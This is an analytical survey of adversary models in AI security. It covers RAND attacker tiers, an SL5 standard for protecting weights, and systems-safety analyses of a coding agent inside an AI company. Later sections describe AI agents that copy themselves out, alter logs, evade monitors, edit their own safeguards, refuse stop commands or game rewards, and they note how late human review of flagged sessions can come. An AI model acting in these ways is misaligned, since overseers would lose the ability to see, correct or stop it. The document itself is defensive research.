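The promise gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. At SL5, RAND claims only that one could plausibly say the system would stop most such operations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades AI companies' safety policies, points out that RAND uses numbers to define its attackers but doesn't put a number on "likely". It gave one company half marks on this criterion, partly because the company promised only security "generally aligned" with SL2.

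A system that would "likely" stop an OC4 operation might have a 90% chance of stopping it or a 99% chance, and the difference matters because attackers can try again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's estimate that the leading nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose one of them aims five at the same company. If the defences have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they have a 99% chance, it is about 5%.

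The three schemes therefore grade different things:

| | Common Criteria | Design basis threat | RAND's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the grade | An attack on one product | None; the authority describes the attacker | An operation, by its resources |
| Who picks the level | The customer or an industry body | The state | The company |
| Money | Counts only through skill, time and equipment | Not in the public outline | Stated for each tier |
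| Insiders | Count through knowledge and access | Stated | Share a tier with crime syndicates |
| Hostile states | Beyond the top of the scale, if the attack is hard enough | Excluded in the United States | The two top tiers |

RAND's scale helps a company plan because it covers many kinds of attack and gives a rough outline of what to build. But it is voluntary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues present their framework as a way to work out what it would take to protect a given secret from a given attacker, and they leave the choice of attacker to the company.

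### Attackers who don't fit the scale

OC4 and OC5 can describe the same government. A leading nation runs OC4 operations all the time but reserves OC5 operations for the few targets it wants most. A company choosing between SL4 and SL5 is therefore guessing how much such a nation wants to target it, even though the tiers look like grades of capability.

The feasibility scores also reflect motive. RAND asked the experts to consider both whether an attacker could use a method and whether he would be willing to, given its costs and risks. A low score for an armed break-in might mean that the attacker has no armed men, or that he has them but doesn't think the weights are worth a diplomatic crisis. The difference matters to a designer because a government can change its mind much faster than it can train a team. Separate scores for ability and willingness would have been more useful.

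Insiders are also awkward to grade, because a senior researcher with a grudge may have no budget or hacking skill but can already reach the files. RAND places her in OC3 alongside syndicates of ten professionals because stopping either takes a similar investment, though it admits that the necessary measures only partly overlap. A company with every defense it needs against outside hackers could therefore think it is close to SL3 even though the researcher could still steal the weights.

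Even the lowest tier of adversary has a good chance of obtaining techniques through people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who rated human and procedural weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every tier. An employee may innocently explain a valuable idea at a conference, and a competitor who hears it only has to remember it, whereas copying weights means moving terabytes of data.

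Attackers can also buy tools they couldn't build themselves. RAND mentions a cable sold for $180 that gives its owner full remote control of a device. It also warns against judging an attack by what it would cost to prepare from scratch. In RAND's example, a way to take over someone's computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to develop or buy. That is 50 times the whole budget of an OC2 attacker. But a state that used it in 50 operations would spend $10,000 on each, and a criminal with an OC2 budget could afford it if he could rent it at that price.

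Criminal markets make it hard to identify the adversary being graded. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses RAND's lower tiers to define the criminals in its models. One is a ransomware gang at roughly OC3, with about ten people and $1 million, seeking an average ransom of about $100,000. A gang that spent $1 million on each victim would soon go bankrupt, so the tier must describe the gang as a whole here, whereas RAND applies it to a single operation. The gang is also an "affiliate", which normally means it uses ransomware written by others, who aren't included in its headcount.

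The best attackers may never appear in the evidence. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND therefore included a few methods that several experts vouched for, even though there was no public evidence of them. Outsiders can't check that testimony, and the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers. But leaving those methods out would have been worse, because a list drawn only from detected attacks would overrepresent the methods of attackers who get caught.

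### How AI moves the grades

RAND defines a tier by comparison. An OC3 operation has up to the capability of ten experienced professionals working for several months, so a single person could in principle reach OC3 if AI did enough of the work. Many more people would then qualify under the same definition.

Suppose an AI assistant lets someone who is proficient extract the garage remote's key in two weeks, where it used to take an expert three. Under the Common Criteria, skill falls from 6 points to 3 and time from 4 to 2, so the total drops from 21 to 16. The attack's rating falls from High to Moderate, and a remote that used to withstand Moderate attackers now withstands only Enhanced-Basic ones. The remote itself has not changed, and it may still be certified as secure.

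Tests suggest that AI is taking over work that used to require skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute grades its cyber tasks by the human experience they usually require. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* said in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute had also tested its first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which usually require over ten years of experience. The Anthropic model's discovery of the old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg is stronger evidence, because experts had already examined these real programs. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw is one of RAND's 38 methods, and RAND warned in 2024 that its scores described feasibility at the time and might change substantially.

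Money also buys more skill than it used to. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports a 2026 finding by the UK institute that models succeed at more cyber tasks when they have a larger budget of tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Zhang concludes that earlier tests with small token budgets underestimated what an attacker could do. RAND lists people and money as separate resources, but an attacker who can pay for a model to do the work has less need to recruit people.

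Other resources are harder for AI to replace. A model can't give a criminal the legal cover that a state gives its spies, or a tap on a telephone network. So AI might make one person as good as a syndicate at finding software flaws but leave him an amateur at planting a spy in the company. A single grade describes such a person poorly. He also has new ways to get at the company's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own coding assistant, if it can read most of the code, may reveal a secret technique to somebody without permission to see it.

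### Why a test score isn't a tier

A model that passes expert-level tests does not necessarily make its user an expert attacker, partly because an operation consists of many steps. If a model completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, it completes all ten only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time, assuming that the steps are independent and the model can't retry a failed one. A tester who reported only the 90% figure would make the model look much more dangerous than it is for carrying out the whole operation. But a real attacker can often retry a failed step or do it himself.

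Results also depend on the number of attempts, as they did with planted text. Zhang asks whether a test should allow five attempts or 100 to represent an attacker's time and money. A hundred would be realistic for an attacker who has copied a program and can work on it at home, but much less so against a live network, where the first few failures may alert the defenders.

Tests of a model alone also leave out its user, whose expertise varies. Uplift trials address this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary sources. In a biosecurity trial that Zhang describes, novices with several AI models answered about four times as accurately as novices with internet search. This is closer to what a tier is meant to describe, but the result applies only to novices. An expert might gain much less, or might gain more from knowing which answers to trust.

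RAND's scores assume that the victim is an average company with ordinary protection, and many cyber tests have no defenders. A good score therefore shows that a model can do certain tasks, and the analyst has to judge which attackers lacked that ability before and which defenses it would get past. A poor score is even harder to use. By Herley's argument, it can't show that the model is safe, because the next user may have a bigger budget or a better way of prompting.

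### A profile in place of a grade

AI developers often describe potential attackers vaguely. Zhang examined the safety policies of twelve companies for descriptions of people who might misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any attacker in these areas. Magic gives the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million worth of computing.

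Magic's student is hard to place on RAND's scale. He is one person, like an OC2 attacker, but he has the time and money of an OC3 attacker, and he has no attack infrastructure. RAND acknowledges that its single scale is a simplification and tells readers to pick the closest tier and adjust. Zhang proposes describing such people by six attributes instead, each with its own tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
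|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the subject, such as microbiology | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
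| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five, which allows 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 different profiles. Zhang works through two of them. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone in a shared university laboratory and has months available but hardly any money. The other is a criminal gang of five with moderate funds and about a week. The two need different tests, even though both might pass for "moderately capable". Evaluators should check whether a model helps the student, who already knows the science, with planning, and whether it gives the gang knowledge about the target that they lack.

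These profiles also show how easily people could disagree about the tiers. Zhang says the student has little experience of AI beyond consumer products, which sounds like the lowest tier of skill, but puts him in the second, for people who run their own models. Zhang also puts the gang, which rents its infrastructure, in the tier for attackers who own theirs. If Zhang, who invented the scheme, can be off by a tier, two companies using it independently probably will be too.

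Zhang's top tiers for time and organisation barely distinguish a routine state operation from the most ambitious one in the world, because RAND's OC4 and OC5 operations both last longer than six months and involve around 100 people or more. Zhang admits that data on expensive operations are scarce. The time tiers are based partly on a study of terrorist plots in which only 272 of 1,360 cases had usable dates, and partly on how long hackers stayed inside a network before somebody noticed. The median was 14 days in 2025, but that figure excludes hackers who were never noticed.

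Zhang's taxonomy also leaves out motive and choice of target, since its attributes cover only what would help someone cause harm with AI. It doesn't combine the six tiers into an overall grade, because Zhang thinks the particular combination is what matters. The taxonomy is therefore good for writing down an adversary model, but a developer still has to decide which profiles to guard against. This is especially hard for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it can't take them back when a stronger attacker appears.

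### Building for the strongest attacker

A company that chooses OC5 has a different problem, because hardly anyone outside government has tried to build defenses against such an attacker. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to set out what those defenses would require. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They think states will want the weights most when AI systems can do AI research by themselves, since a stolen copy could then help build its successors.

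Their design puts the company's most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside. Within it, the weights stay in "enclaves", each in a single facility, where computers run only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop anyone from copying the weights out, even if every other defense fails. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 kilobytes a second (both figures are invented for illustration), copying them out would take more than three years. The limit protects ideas much less, because a page of text describing a technique would get through in less than a second.

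The draft's limit on data transfer also gets in the way of legitimate work. Companies may want to train one model in several places at once, which requires sending large amounts of data between sites. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible. They also leave open whether a long-distance link can be made safe from a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

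This first version deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff. Most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would need are still to come. The draft classifies a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but contains no measures specific to that threat. It also requires companies to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on their models. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no known method does this reliably against a sophisticated adversary, and they don't know whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

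Testing the finished system would be difficult too. The American nuclear regulator can send a mock assault team to a power plant because the attackers in its design basis threat are few enough to imitate. No company can hire 1,000 people with secret expertise and have them attack its network for years. A company could test parts of the design with smaller teams, but it would have to rely mainly on argument to support the claim that the whole system would stop an OC5 operation.

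## Listing the components of an AI system, from the model to the regulator

Thiergart and colleagues designed their SL5 standard mainly to protect one component, the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters, monitors or staff. Much of what keeps a model from doing harm is therefore outside the weights, so anyone listing the components of an AI system has to decide whether to stop at the model, include the product built on it, or extend the list to the company and its regulators.

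### The model and what surrounds it

The *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in January 2025, used fairly narrow definitions of both a system and safety. It defined a system as one or more models combined with other parts, such as a user interface or content filters, and safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe, who works on system safety at Delft University of Technology, objects to both definitions in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). He had earlier applied seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI in a chapter titled *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

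Dobbe objects that the first definition leaves out people and the rules they work under, so anyone who adopts it will tend to overlook remedies such as training the users or banning a particular use. He objects that the second confuses safety with reliability. A face recognition system that never makes a mistake can still help a malicious owner persecute people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots get live measurements and know how to respond when the weather changes. He concludes that claims about the safety of a model on its own are meaningless, and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical jobs, he would rather use a simpler model built for the purpose.

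McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use a humanoid robot to show why context matters in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it has to limit the force it uses. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the best safeguard may be a way to turn off the robot's autonomy before they start work. One of the three also advised on an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer could fit one motor to each wheel or use various combinations of wheels and axles. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

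McDermid and colleagues call safety work on the model "upstream" and work on its use in context "downstream". They are downstream engineers themselves, but they give good reasons for working upstream too. One is that stolen weights could cause trouble in many fields at once. They compare this to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. Another is that downstream analysts can learn from tests of a model which kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

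A third reason is that products and safeguards may share a model, and therefore its weaknesses. Suppose a company has two AI models check every change to its code, and each misses 1% of the dangerous changes. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one dangerous change in 10,000. But if both are versions of one underlying model with the same blind spots, they could both miss one in 100, and adding a third version would hardly help.

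The strongest argument for testing models is that some results hold in every context. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it can't do so in any product, even one sold by a careless company. Developers use this "inability" argument to justify releasing models. McDermid and colleagues doubt that the argument can be very strong without a full understanding of the model, which they consider unrealistic. But the reasoning is valid, and it matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because others then decide what to build around them.

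A finding that a model can do something dangerous is hard to interpret on its own. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to get past a model's safeguards often succeed in tens of per cent of tests, while a traditional safety target might be at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Whether that gap is alarming depends on what the model is connected to and who can use it.

The dispute is therefore partly about which question to ask, because the question determines where to draw the system's boundary, as with the household telephone in the *Fault Tree Handbook*. An analyst studying the theft of a model's weights should draw it around the model and the machines that hold it, but one studying why a patient got the wrong drug has to include the hospital. Regulators also differ in how much they can assess. A maritime authority can judge an AI system that plans voyages, but it has neither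 the legal power nor the staff to consider what would happen if the same flaw disrupted bookings for ships, trains and aircraft together. McDermid and colleagues would have a national AI regulator consider that wider risk, and it could also advise the authorities in each industry.

### From the agent up to society

Leveson's hierarchy of controllers is a natural way to organise a list that extends beyond the model. A 2026 essay by Sourbut, which borrows the title of Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, adapts the hierarchy to AI. Sourbut did this kind of modelling for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. The adapted hierarchy has an AI agent and its user at the bottom. Above them are the research and development process that produces the agent and the systems that deploy and monitor it, then company leadership, then "society", which includes regulators, courts and insurers.

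For an agent that writes software inside a company, a similar list might look like this:

| Component | What it can do | What it learns from | How control could weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes code and issues commands | Instructions, files, results of its commands | It misunderstands the task |
| Tools | Run the commands | The commands themselves | They give the model more access than it needs |
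| Monitors | Flag or block actions | Logs of the model's work | The logs are incomplete or false |
| Staff | Give tasks, approve changes, stop the agent | Alerts and the agent's explanations | They approve without reading |
| Management | Sets policies, budgets and deployment | Reports from staff | Nobody updates the policies |
| Regulators | Make rules and investigate | Reports from companies | They have too few analysts, or the industry captures them |

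Sourbut suggests going through such a list and checking what each controller can observe, how it interprets what it observes, how it decides and what it can do. These checks are close to the four conditions for effective control that Leveson and Stephanopoulos took from cybernetics. If an agent copies itself to an outside computer, for example, the company fails the first and last checks, because the new copy doesn't appear in the logs and the company can't switch it off.

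The order of the levels isn't always clear. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems that use machine learning and found that an AI component could end up controlling the people who were meant to control it. One system, in the Netherlands, predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis. Officially, a doctor makes the final decision, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on the system's alarm, the alarm in effect controls the doctor. An analyst who drew only the official arrangement would miss the hazard of a doctor ordering the wrong test because of a false alarm.

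The other two systems were a program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient and a set of tools that turn text into pictures for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues drew the system boundaries around processes such as collecting data, building the model and using its output, because developers can choose the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them. For the picture tools, "use of the tool" was too vague a boundary, since nobody could say which hazards a user could control within it. Narrowing it to making and sharing one storyboard solved this, because a person chooses the prompt and decides whether to publish.

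They also had to broaden the definition of a loss. Everybody agrees that an aircraft crash is a loss, but the losses for the picture tools included creativity and diversity, and people disagree about when those have been lost. The study is useful mainly for showing that the steps of STPA can be applied to AI. The lead author carried out the analyses and the other two reviewed them, so the study doesn't show whether another team would have found the same hazards.

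### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to analyse an AI developer this way. It covers a company's use of its own models, in particular a coding agent that can change the company's software and perhaps the systems that train and test the agent's successors. Loss of control here means that people can no longer reliably restrict, audit, reverse or stop the changes AI makes in time to prevent serious harm.

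The company is a generic one, based on public documents from real AI developers, research on controlling AI, and the law. It is assumed to have substantial safeguards already. AI monitors read the agent's sessions, people review its code before it joins the company's codebase, and unusual commands need approval. Among real developers, OpenAI reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and escalating roughly 1,000 moderately serious cases in five months. At Anthropic, human reviewers looked at about 30 summaries a week.

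The six losses they list all fall on the developer, such as stolen secrets, lost revenue and lost control over its own code. Harm to the public isn't on the list because they treat society as a separate stakeholder at a higher level. Leaving it out keeps the analysis manageable, but a regulator would have to start with a different list.

Each of the three chosen methods helps an analyst find a different kind of problem. With STECA, the analyst looks for gaps in the plan for running a system. With STPA, the analyst looks for commands that could be unsafe, and with FRAM, for ways that ordinary work could erode controls that were initially sound.

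#### STECA: actions without owners

Fleming introduced STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) in a 2015 MIT thesis. It is for systems that exist only as a "concept of operations", a document that describes who will control what and how they will know what is going on. The analyst checks whether each control loop in the document is complete, whether somebody is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate.

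AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety policies, risk reports and laws. Where these were silent about who governs something, they recorded a gap instead of guessing. In a second pass, the analyst compares the requirements with research, journalism and whistleblowers' accounts, and marks each as met, violated or unknown. The first pass covered 15 controllers and 21 control relationships and produced about 50 findings. Four important actions had no named owner:

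- Keeping the policy on what the agent may access up to date.
- Assessing the risk of catastrophe from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California law requires.
- Pausing or restricting a model, or sending its work elsewhere, if the company loses confidence in it.
- Reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, if a threat is imminent, within 24 hours.

A company may well have given these jobs to somebody without saying so publicly, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But the second and fourth are legal duties, so outsiders should be able to find out who performs them. The documents also describe what enforces the rules, namely a list of permitted commands and a sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach, but they don't identify who sets the rules. Reviewers see each code change separately, so perhaps nobody notices how far many small exceptions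 have loosened the rules.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can expand the use of a model before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching power to cut it back. This seems a little too strong, because their own list of control relationships allows the same officer to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. But nobody on the list is assigned to pause a model already in use. That is still a serious gap, because in an emergency people would first have to work out who has the authority.

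#### STPA: a stop command that comes too late

For STPA, they simplified the company to an oversight team, a software engineer, the agent and the codebase. Both the team and the engineer can stop the agent. The engineer also gives it instructions and changes its permissions, while the oversight team can replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent writes code and runs commands. From eight hazards, they traced one as an example:

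| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Losses | Secrets leak, or people lose control of the code |
| Hazard | The safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do, or how independently it works |
| Constraint | Safeguards must always match the model; if they don't, the company must detect this and strengthen them or restrict the model |
| Unsafe control action | The oversight team stops the agent after it has already produced something harmful |

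The paper's table of loss scenarios lists four possible explanations for the late stop. The team may recognise the danger but need approvals that take too long. The warning may be stuck in a queue, or it may have arrived among so many routine messages that nobody noticed it. Or the team may act quickly, but only after automated systems have picked up the harmful code and passed it on. A faster stop command would help in some of these cases but not in the last.

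A rough calculation shows how little time the team may have. In the public accounts that give a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent works for an hour and takes an action every ten seconds, it will have taken 360 actions by the end of the session, and the first will be about 90 minutes old when somebody looks at it. Some safeguards, such as blocking unusual commands, work in real time, but they have to recognise the danger from a single action.

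Carlucci and colleagues also list the hazard that the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. This seems to match the late stop better, though their table doesn't link the two. The constraints for that hazard include the more useful remedy, which is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the monitors have caught up. This is like waiting until the water is fully on before adding catalyst to the English reactor. Developers would have to wait longer for their code, but the company would no longer depend on someone pressing "stop" in time.

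#### FRAM: ordinary work that wears controls down

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel described in a 2012 book, starts from activities instead of controllers. The analyst calls each activity a "function" and describes it by up to six aspects: its input, its output, what must be true before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its timing. Two functions are coupled if the output of one, for example, serves as the input of the other or regulates it. Every function varies a little from day to day, and the analyst looks for ordinary variations that could combine into something dangerous, an effect Hollnagel calls resonance.

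The coding agent's system has four main functions: a developer uses the agent, the agent writes code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept it, and monitors check the sessions. One group provides the computers, and another sets policies that affect all four functions. The monitors work after the fact, so the company may accept code before they have scored the session that produced it.

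Carlucci and colleagues found four patterns. In the first, the controls weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to the permissions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all respond to the same pressure to work faster. Suppose four safeguards each independently miss one dangerous change in ten. All four will miss the same change in one case out of 10,000. If each weakens until it misses one in five, that rises to 16 in 10,000. Anyone checking a single safeguard would see its misses double, while the combined risk has risen sixteenfold.

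The second pattern is sudden. The company replaces the model, and the new one behaves differently from the one the monitors were set up to watch. The controls may no longer suit the new model, even though they haven't changed.

In the third, the agent's own work gradually becomes the standard for judging it. The agent reads the codebase before each task, and more and more of the code, tests and documentation there is its own earlier work. If the agent consistently overlooks a kind of error, the tests will come to miss it too.

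The last pattern concerns the explanation the agent submits with its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first will tend to check whether the code does what the agent claims, instead of working out what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could test this cheaply by having some reviewers read the code before the explanation and comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

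They discarded two other patterns. In one, the agent leaked secrets through side effects of its work, which seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software quality management. Dropping these makes the remaining four a little more credible, since it suggests they didn't keep every pattern that sounded worrying.

#### What the study can support

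This analysis relies on public documents. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, and a company's account of its own procedures is a poor substitute. Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns occur in practice. They also used language models to suggest patterns and to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which another model instance grouped into the 35 types in their table. They verified the scenarios but warn that using the models may have skewed what they considered.

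They don't rank their findings because they had no data on how often things go wrong or how bad the results would be. This is better than inventing scores, but it leaves a manager with the long, unranked list that critics of STPA complain about. They think someone inside a company with access to its incident records should rank the findings. They recommend giving auditors regular figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The public would see only summaries, since the details could help an attacker.

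They argue, correctly, that tests of a model alone wouldn't have revealed these problems. But this is a weak test of the three methods, because no test of a model could reveal who has the authority to pause it. A harder test would be whether an experienced engineer could have found the same problems without the methods, but the study didn't make that comparison. Its most solid result is the missing owners, because anyone can check for them in the published policies.

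### Causes of lost control, sorted by part of the loop

In the last step of STPA, an analyst needs ideas about what might go wrong with an AI system in particular. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer a table of prompts for this in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They consider a simple case in which a person controls a process that includes an AI system, and they examine each part of the control loop in turn.

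| Part of the loop | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| How the person decides | The rules are missing or outdated; the organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off; a quiet period persuades people to relax the rules; the person is too slow |
| What the person believes | The AI has other goals than the person thinks, or is more or less capable; conditions have changed since the tests |
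| The AI itself | It ignores a command that conflicts with its goals, or because it judges that obeying would be dangerous |
| The command on its way to the AI | The AI treats the real controller as an impostor and refuses the command |

The entries about decisions are probably the most useful, because they don't depend on speculation about future AI. A hospital that has dismissed half its schedulers can't easily turn off the program that replaced them, even if everyone agrees it is making mistakes, because too few schedulers remain to do the work. Testing the stop button wouldn't reveal this problem, since the button works and the staff know when to press it.

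An AI that disobeys for a good reason is harder to deal with. The human operators Leveson describes sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure, and an AI system might do the same. But a controller who sees only that the AI has refused a command can't tell whether it has spotted a danger or is pursuing a goal of its own. Designers can reduce the problem by making "stop" safe in as many situations as possible, so that the AI rarely has a good reason to refuse it.

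Barrett and colleagues tried their table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and they found it straightforward to use. This is a weak test, since they wrote both the table and the example. They also left out a good deal, including management and regulators as controllers, groups of AI agents, and AI that changes its own training. Their table therefore covers only the lower part of the hierarchy. It also isn't independent of the coding-agent study, since Fillingham worked on both.

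### Where the methods strain

Safety engineers are used to replacing parts. If a garage door's new motor has the same rated force as the old one, the earlier analysis still applies. But a new AI model can do things the old one couldn't, and nobody has a complete list of them. Rismani and colleagues identified this as a kind of loss scenario that conventional STPA doesn't normally cover, because the systems it is usually applied to have fixed capabilities. The analyst can easily write the constraint ("the safeguards must match the model") but may not know whether the company has met it.

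Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of every change, which are standard in other industries. Both take a lot of work. McDermid and colleagues point out that engineers do most safety analysis by hand, and consider this unworkable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They suggest automating it, perhaps with AI. That may be unavoidable, but if the model doing the analysis has the same blind spots as the model it analyzes, the company again has two checkers that miss the same things.

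Another difficulty is that nobody has specified how a general-purpose model should behave in each situation. Chemical engineers use a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which they consider what would happen if each flow in a plant had no material, too much, or the wrong substance. "Too much" is meaningful only because somebody intended a certain amount. McDermid and colleagues propose a similar list for AI, based on general kinds of misbehaviour. One is distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in training. For a self-driving car that learned in France, the analyst might check whether German road signs have the same sizes and meanings. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and it is easier to apply to a car than to a system that might be asked anything.

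Dobbe cites Leveson's 1995 view that the worst trouble with ordinary software comes when no one knows what a program is meant to do, or what it must never do. The English reactor had a bad rule, but an engineer could read it and see what it required when a fault signal came on. A language model has no such rule to read, though analysts can still write constraints for the things around it, such as "no code from the agent runs before an independent check". Safety then depends more on the check, which explains why so many findings about the coding agent concern reviewers and monitors.

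The last difficulty is the one Sourbut considers special to AI. In Leveson's diagrams, commands go down the hierarchy and information comes back up. A valve can fail, but it can't lobby the regulator. An AI agent, whether it follows someone's orders or pursues a goal nobody intended, could in principle act on any level above it:

- It could deceive its user or alter the logs.
- It could sabotage the research that its developers use to check it.
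- It could spread propaganda or influence legislation.

Sourbut expects control to be lost through a series of such events, each making the next easier, and not necessarily all at once. Some of them need no hostile intent. For example, if a company automates most of its research, fewer employees can notice or report a problem, and a handful of people make the important decisions. The essay gives no probabilities, and influence over legislation is much further from present practice than altered logs. But the lower levels are already exposed. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's acknowledgement that its internal coding agents can read the code of their own safeguards and might try to modify them.

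An analyst can include this in the diagram by adding, for each component, the ways it could change what its controller sees, believes or can do. This is straightforward in STPA, where false feedback is already a standard kind of loss scenario. It is harder in FRAM, which assumes that people and machines vary because they are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues concede that an agent that adapted its behaviour to evade its monitors would violate that assumption.

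## When the AI system itself is treated as an adversary

An AI agent that adapted its behaviour to get past its monitors would be an adversary in the full sense. Yudkowsky and others argue that developers should design safeguards as if the model were an adversary, without waiting to find out whether it is. Their argument has four steps:

1. A directed search finds rare failures that chance would almost never reach.
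2. Training an AI model is a directed search, and so is planning by a capable model.
3. What the search is looking for can conflict with a safeguard, whether or not anyone means harm.
4. Developers should therefore design safeguards as they would against an adversary.

### Searches with nobody behind them

Few people dispute that a directed search beats chance, as it does with the lock whose dials click. But a search can find only failures that exist. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, a forum post that defends the overall argument, concedes that if the security assumptions are all true, the system is safe however capable the searcher is. A designer could conclude that she should simply make her assumptions true and ignore the searcher.

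The trouble is that she can rarely tell whether they are true. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site, compares bridges with ciphers. A bridge builder needs one design that stands up. A cipher designer needs one that resists every attack the enemy can think of. If S(d) means that design d stands and R(d, a) means that design d resists attack a, the two tasks are:

- Bridge: there is a d such that S(d).
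- Cipher: there is a d such that, for every a, R(d, a).

Testing a thousand attacks shows only how the system handles those thousand. Arbital offers this as a metaphor, and a bridge also has to survive every wind it meets. But engineers know roughly how strong the wind gets, and the wind isn't aimed at the weakest bolt. Cryptographers can at least give mathematical reasons for thinking their assumptions hold. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so the comparison with bridges is correct but not very reassuring.

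Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, criticized the comparison with security in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky. He was mainly concerned with training models to have good values. He wrote that this work usually involves no intelligent adversary looking for flaws in the method, because the mathematics of training isn't "thinking back". He accepted that models sometimes "game" their training by scoring well without doing what their developers wanted. But he thought researchers had made enormous progress on this, mostly by first training models on large amounts of text. One of his examples was the language model RoBERTa, which relied less on superficial shortcuts in a small set of examples, and more on real features of language, after more of this early training.

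A critic replied that training, even without thinking, searches possible programs for one that scores well, and that the program it finds may be able to think. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary that could reason about people's defenses, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. So the two disagreed mainly about how often training produces a misaligned model. The critic thought that most combinations of training data and scoring rule would produce one, while Pope was much more optimistic. Settling this requires evidence, whether or not training is called "adversarial".

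The argument is harder to apply to planning. In an older version, one part of an AI system proposes plans and another grades them, so a strong enough planner will eventually find a bad plan that the grader rates highly. The forum post acknowledges that modern models aren't built this way. But developers now sell agents that do something similar when they spend hours trying one approach after another until a test passes.

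### Conflict without malice

A search can defeat a safeguard without any hostility. The forum post describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. He might have hoped for insects that restrained their breeding, but some groups instead ate more of their own eggs and larvae, while others developed more slowly or became less fertile. Several traits could keep a population small, and selection favored some that nobody had in mind.

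Arbital's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses the actions that maximise a number it receives through a reward channel. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the channel and so could teach AIXI to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get a higher number by seizing the channel. AIXI would still be working exactly as defined. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power, but the same conflict can arise in ordinary training. Suppose a company rewards a model for working code and penalises every vulnerability its reviewers find. If the model writes working code with a vulnerability they can't find, it gets the full reward, and training makes such code more likely.

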